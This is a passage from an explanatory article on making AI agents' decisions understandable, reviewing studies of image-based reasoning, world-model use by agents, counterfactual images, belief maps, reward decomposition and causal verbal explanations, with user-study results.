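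The other explanation is that models are trained on many videos of people folding paper but few detailed descriptions of it, so they learn more about how folding looks than about how to put it into words. I find this explanation more convincing for paper folding. The diagram of the folds already determines where every hole will end up, so a drawing of the half-unfolded sheet adds no new information and can only make the answer easier to work out.

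Drawing didn't help with mazes or Sokoban. For mazes, the most accurate version of the model recorded no positions. Small networks trained to read the model's position from its internal activity were right almost every time. The model was keeping track of where it was, but its text didn't show this, and there was no picture.

Differences between the tests may explain why the Sokoban result seems to conflict with Agima's large gain from imagined pictures on four-box puzzles. Wu and colleagues used one-box puzzles, and their version without pictures could write down where everything was. Agima without pictures could output only its moves. Together, the results suggest that some record of the board helps on hard puzzles, and that on easy ones the record needn't be a picture.

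### Agents that can look ahead but don't

A thinking image shows whatever the model decided to draw, but a simulated future comes from a separate world model and can differ from what the agent expected. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models access to a world model. At each step, an agent could either take an action or simulate its result. In the paper's illustration, an agent trapped in a room simulates breaking down a metal door and crawling through a vent. It learns that the door won't give way and takes the vent.

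The tasks included games such as Sokoban, physical tasks such as moving around a house and controlling a robot arm, and questions about images. For the games and physical tasks, the "world model" was an exact copy of the simulated environment, so its predictions were correct. For the questions, it was Wan2.1, a video generator. The table shows results for five of the models, and its success rates are for the games and physical tasks.

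| Model | Used it on image questions | Used it on games and physical tasks | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.9% | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 36.8% | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.2% | 22.1% | 37% | 33% |

On the image questions, five of the nine models consulted the world model in fewer than 1% of cases. The models used it more on the other tasks, but only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did slightly better with access than without. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every task and scored 8 points lower. Forcing agents to simulate before every action made the results worse still. Since the predictions on these tasks were exact, the problem lay in how the agents used them.

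Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. Some agents overrode a simulation with their own confident reasoning, and others kept simulating without making progress. Agents also tended to use the world model to confirm a guess rather than to compare options. In the locked room, an agent that had already settled on the door might simulate only the door and never find out about the vent.

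A simulated future in an agent's log shows what information the agent received, but that information may not have influenced the action that followed. If the simulation showed the door holding firm and the agent charged at it anyway, the agent wasn't acting on the simulation. If the simulation showed the door breaking and the agent then broke it down, the agent may have decided to do so before requesting the simulation. The nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish how newer agents behave, and GPT-5 did a little better with access to simulations than the older GPT-4o did.

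### One model, four results

Four of these studies tested BAGEL, with very different results. When Yu and colleagues had it draw its own helper pictures without special training, it did worse on eight of ten tasks. Chu and colleagues found that it couldn't write a single answer on a card, even though its text module could answer 83% of a set of the same questions. After Wu and colleagues trained it on folding and cubes, it did better with pictures than with words. The panoramas that Yang and colleagues taught it to draw were decorative under the usual training but affected its answers under View Dropout. The tasks varied across the studies as well as the training, but only the training changed in Yang and colleagues' comparison. A decorative picture in one system therefore doesn't show that models can't reason with pictures.

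A second set of experiments by Chu and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that pixels aren't the obstacle. They trained small models from scratch to take in and produce images, with no text tokens. Each model reads a problem on a canvas, adds a step of working, and takes the new canvas as its next input. One task was to trace tangled curves and add up the numbers along them. A model that worked step by step solved 49.2% of new problems, compared with 17.0% for one that had to fill in the answer at once. On word problems, the step-by-step model got 78.6% right, while models that answered at once stayed near 1%.

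Pictures play the same role in these models as text does in a language model, because each step depends on the picture the previous step produced. But these pictures contain many printed digits and words, so a person following the working on a word problem is reading it, much as she would read a language model's reasoning. The experiments are good evidence that a network can reason in pixels, but much weaker evidence that a person could work out why it gave its answer from a scene with no writing in it.

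## What must be added to the frames before people can tell why an agent acted?

A scene without writing can be easier to interpret beside a second scene. If a robot stops at a closed gate, its owner may not know whether it stopped because of the gate, the dog behind it or a low battery. If she also gets an image of the same gate open, with a note that the robot would then have gone through, she knows that it stopped because the gate was closed. She has then learned what would have changed the robot's choice, which is the last of the four questions about an agent's choice. Other additions can help show what the agent expected, valued and rejected.

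### Adding a situation in which the agent would have acted differently

Singh and colleagues built a reverse world model that generates images of this kind for a DreamerV3 agent by working back from the action the user wanted and the situation that action would lead to. To train it, they reversed the agent's recorded experience, removed the rewards, and paired each image with the action that had led to it.

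They intend the image to show how the world would have had to look for the agent to take the wanted action. Bayes' theorem suggests why it might:

P(before | after, action) ∝ P(after | before, action) × P(action | before) × P(before)

The middle term on the right-hand side is how often the agent took the action in that situation in the recordings. If the agent never turned right when there was lava on the right, the reverse model is unlikely to generate a situation with lava on the right as what came before a right turn. But the recordings can include actions from early in training, when the agent behaved differently. Singh and colleagues don't report checking whether the finished policy takes the wanted action in the generated situations.

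The researchers tested the images on 70 people, using agents that made coffee in a simple game world from odd ingredients such as lava. They changed something in each agent's surroundings so that it failed, and participants had to work out what had changed. Everyone saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with an image from the reverse model. Participants picked one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

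| What the researchers did | Correct with the images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the task didn't require | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

In the first row, the agent failed without an object it didn't need. It may have been using the object as a landmark. People find it hard to guess a reason they would never have had themselves, and only one of the 33 people without the images worked this one out, compared with ten of the 37 who had them.

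The images show situations before the action, so the study doesn't show that people learn an agent's reasons by watching its imagined future. The researchers also deliberately overfitted the agents by training each one in a single fixed layout, so it couldn't cope with changes to that layout. The reverse model learned from the same experience and could generate little else, so participants could look for the difference between the generated picture and the real one. If an agent had trained in a thousand kitchens, the generated kitchen might differ from the real one in many ways that didn't affect the agent's choice.

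No group received the same information in words, such as "The agent expected a cow next to the stove." The images may have helped because they were pictures, or just because they contained information the other group lacked.

### Earlier tests of altered situations

Earlier studies had mixed results. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) sorted screens from Pacman by the action an agent took in each. They trained a network to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another while changing as little as possible. In one example, the agent takes a detour to a pill. In the altered screen, a ghost is gone and the agent takes the direct path, which suggests it had been avoiding the ghost.

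Huber and colleagues showed people five typical moments from each of three agents and asked which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. People who saw altered screens answered correctly for 1.65 of the three agents on average, compared with 0.8 for people who didn't. But they were no better at choosing which agent would score the most points or survive the longest. Huber and colleagues explain that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score a lot by eating ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

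When the researchers fed the altered screens back to the three agents, only 46% to 59% led to the intended action. The test may have slightly understated the success rate, because it repeated one altered screen four times, while the agents normally receive the last four screens and can detect motion. Still, someone who trusted these images would often have been wrong about what would change an agent's choice.

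*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) avoided this problem by searching the game for situations the agent could reach in which it would take the other action. In a study of 121 people, those who saw these situations correctly predicted 76.19% of an agent's actions, compared with 70.94% for those who saw images from GANterfactual-RL. Every group saw explanations, so the study can't show how much either kind helped.

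The same participants also had to match each of two agents to its priority. One agent preferred routes that took little effort and walked around walls, while the other preferred quick routes and chopped through them. Participants picked the right agent 53.17% of the time with RACCER's situations and 58.62% with the other images, a difference that could easily be chance. Random guessing would score 50%, so participants could barely identify an agent's priority even though they could predict its actions.

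*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) altered the agent's past actions instead of its surroundings. Given a simulated car crash, it searched for a similar sequence of actions that would have avoided the crash. All 60 participants learned which action to change, and half also learned what to do instead. Both groups then tried to diagnose new crashes without help. The group that had learned what to do instead identified the right action 42.59% of the time, and the other group 42.22%. They found a way to avoid the crash in 17.03% and 18.5% of cases, respectively.

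The extra information made people more confident but no more accurate. It also wasn't about the agent's reasons. For example, a driver can learn that braking earlier would have prevented a crash without learning why the car didn't brake.

### Adding a map of what the agent expects

An agent's expectations can lead it to choose well or badly even if it has no world model to render. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) studies agents that learn only a value, Q(s,a), for each action a in each state s. It adds a "belief map", H(s,a), which records how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there if it starts with action a in state s.

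The agent learns the map alongside its values. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves the value of an action a little way toward the reward just received plus the value of the best next action. The map follows the same rule, but counts visits where Q-learning adds rewards:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γH(s′,a′) − H(s,a)]

Here α sets how far the map moves and γ is the discount. The term 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and zeros elsewhere, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest value there. If H and Q both start at zero, then at every point in training

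Q(s,a) = Σ H(s,a)[x] × R(x)

where x runs over every pair of state and action, and R(x) is the reward for that pair. The expected visits, multiplied by their rewards, add up to exactly the value that the agent uses to choose.

Suppose both tunnels at the fork in the mine now contain ore. The agent earns 10 points each time it visits the ore and loses 20 each time it visits the lava, and future rewards are not discounted.

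| Tunnel | Expected visits to ore | Expected visits to lava | Points from ore | Points from lava | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.3 | 9 | −6 | 3 |

The agent expects slightly more ore on the right but goes left to avoid the lava. A video of the left-hand tunnel would show ore, so a viewer would naturally assume that the agent went there for it.

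The belief map shows what the agent expected, and comparing the maps for two actions helps show what it rejected. Yau and colleagues made such comparisons for an agent that drives a simulated taxi. In one case, the map for the second-best action showed that the taxi would stay stuck. In another, the maps showed two equally good routes.

An agent's belief map can reveal a mistaken expectation that an accurate simulation would miss. In blackjack, a player whose cards total more than 21 loses. Yau and colleagues trained one agent on a small, fixed set of recorded games, and it stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21. Simulating the game from the same hand would have shown what was likely to happen, but not the overestimate behind the agent's choice.

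The researchers also proved that nobody can reliably recover these expectations from a trained agent's values. If two routes each lead to a reward of 2, the agent's value for the starting point is 2 whichever route it expects to take. The map therefore has to be learned during training.

Because the map adds up visits, it loses the connections between them. Entries of 0.5 for the ore and 0.5 for the lava could mean that the agent expects to reach exactly one of them, or that it expects to reach both or neither. The map also can't show which feature of a state led the agent to expect what it did. Without the rewards, a viewer can't tell whether a likely state is a goal or a drawback that the agent accepts.

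The method works best when someone can list all the states. For a game about balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 states. Such a list isn't practical for a robot's camera images. The researchers also tried neural networks, but these start with random numbers, so the proof that the map matches the values no longer holds. They suggest mapping concepts instead of states, so that a chess program could explain a move by pointing to a knight it expects to be pinned later. They didn't test whether the maps help people understand agents.

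### Adding a separate score for each kind of reward

Reward decomposition adds the part of the table that shows points. Designers divide the reward into named types, and the agent learns a separate value for each:

R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a) and Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

where c runs over the types, such as ore and lava. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. An engineer can display the parts as a bar chart beside each action. For the fork, the bars would be 8 and −2 on the left, and 9 and −6 on the right.

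These bars show what the agent valued and how the rejected action scored on the same terms. They also partly show what would have changed the choice. The agent would have gone right if it had expected to lose fewer than 3 points to lava there instead of 6. But the bars don't show what would have to be different about the tunnel, or even what the agent expects to happen. A score of −6 could mean a 30% chance of losing 20 points or the certainty of losing 6.

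*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the bars on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets each turn. Some saw reward bars, some saw saliency maps, some saw both and some saw neither. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. Afterwards, the participants described how the agent made its decisions.

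Only the group that saw both the bars and the saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. Pooled together, everyone who saw the bars also did significantly better than everyone who didn't. The advantage of seeing saliency maps was smaller and only borderline significant. How well people predicted the agent's next move depended heavily on the situation, and there was no evidence that any group improved as the game went on.

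The bars also showed that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this to its training, in which it had learned from its own random experiments. Nobody could have learned this from watching the trained agent play, because it apparently never attacked its own side unless it had no alternative. Only eight participants noticed the exaggerated expectation, and all eight had seen the bars.

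Saliency maps need more caution. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that the explanations researchers draw from them are often subjective and impossible to disprove. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted an agent's behavior equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. Anderson and colleagues made better-grounded maps than most by changing one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much each bar changed.

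In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify agents' priorities. One of their simulated cars, the "Good Citizen", earned 8 points for being in the right-hand lane and 1 for speeding up. For another, "Fast and Furious", these two rewards were reversed. Some participants saw still images with reward bars, and the others saw short videos without bars. The researchers also varied whether the scenes showed moments when the agent's choice mattered a lot or situations it met often.

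The bars helped people more than the choice of moments did. In a second experiment, with Pacman agents, seeing important moments also helped, and combining them with the bars was useful when two priorities were close. So people learned more about an agent's priorities from a still picture with numbers than from a video of its behavior. The videos showed real behavior, but an imagined future without scores would leave out the same information.

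The Pacman result is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the people who saw the bars had an advantage. An agent's priorities in the game don't follow directly from its rewards. A normal pill is worth the least, but the maze contains so many that an agent with the standard rewards concentrates on them. Septon and colleagues therefore determined each agent's preferences by watching its actions and values over several games. The correct answers were based partly on the kind of numbers that the bars displayed.

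### What if nobody named the right parts?

Huber and colleagues point out that the bars are available only if designers divided the reward before training, whereas anyone can generate altered screens for an agent that has already been trained. Dividing the reward takes little extra work when designers have already written it as a sum of parts, as with the simulated cars. But robots that learn only by copying human demonstrations have no reward to divide.

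Even a carefully divided reward can miss the feature that decided the choice. Suppose ore always lay in bright tunnels during training, so the agent learned to expect ore wherever there is light. When it enters a bright but empty tunnel, its ore bar is high. An extra bar for brightness would read zero, because the agent never earned a reward for light. The bars would correctly show that the agent was seeking ore, but not that the light had made it expect some. Darkening the tunnel in the image could reveal this, if the agent then turned away.

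An engineer could also train a new network to predict how much time an already trained agent will spend in bright places. The prediction might be accurate, but the agent wouldn't have used it to choose. The original bars are more likely to be faithful because they add up to the total that determines the action. Splitting Dreamer's value estimate into parts would give weaker evidence, since its policy doesn't compare values when it acts.

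The names can mislead people too. If a designer calls a component "safety" but calculates it only from the distance to the car in front, a high safety bar doesn't show whether pedestrians are safe. People reading the bars need to know what each one measures.

### Adding answers in words

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that answers "why?" and "why not?" questions about an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers first drew a graph of which actions affect which parts of the game, and how those parts lead to destroying the enemy's units and buildings. The program then learned how strong each connection was during the agent's training.

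The program answers "why?" by following the graph from the action to the goals and reporting the first and last links. It answers "why not?" by doing the same for the action the user asked about and keeping only the differences. In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent had one depot, and the program calculates that barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had already had three depots. It answers that a depot was more desirable because the goal was to destroy more units and buildings.

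That sentence covers what the agent expected, valued and rejected. The program left out the figure of three depots, so the sentence doesn't show what would have changed the agent's choice.

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups and showed them all clips of the game. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They earned two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

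| What people saw in addition to the clips | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal answers | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal answers | 10.20 |
| Answers naming only the relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Nothing | 8.53 |

The causal answers did significantly better than the last two conditions. The more detailed ones didn't do significantly better than nothing, which fits Miller's finding that people want only a few causes. The answers also came with a diagram of the relevant part of the graph, so the study can't separate the effect of the words from that of the diagram.

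A program separate from the agent wrote the answers. In StarCraft II, the simplest version of the program's model predicted the agent's actions 94.7% of the time, but in a game about a walking robot no version reached 57%. Even an accurate model can give the wrong reason. If the agent built depots out of a habit left over from training, the program's answer would still be that the agent built them to destroy more enemies.

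### Comparing pictures and words for the same agent

None of these user studies gave one group an agent's rendered futures and another group a verbal explanation of the same choices. Singh and colleagues had no verbal group, and Madumal and colleagues used clips of real play instead of rendered futures. The results can't be compared across studies either, because finding a missing cow and predicting a move in StarCraft II are different tasks.

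A fair comparison would use one agent and the same set of choices. Some people would see the rendered future alone, and others would also get reward bars, an altered situation or a sentence. Another group would get only the sentence. The sentence and the altered situation would need to contain the same information, so that any difference came from the form. Everyone would then predict what the agent would do after specific changes, such as a new bridge over the lava, and the researchers would make those changes to check the predictions.

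Researchers would need to score these predictions rather than ask people how well they understood. Huber and colleagues' participants understood the agents better with altered screens but weren't more satisfied with the explanations. People who saw ACTER's full advice felt more confident but were no better at diagnosing crashes.
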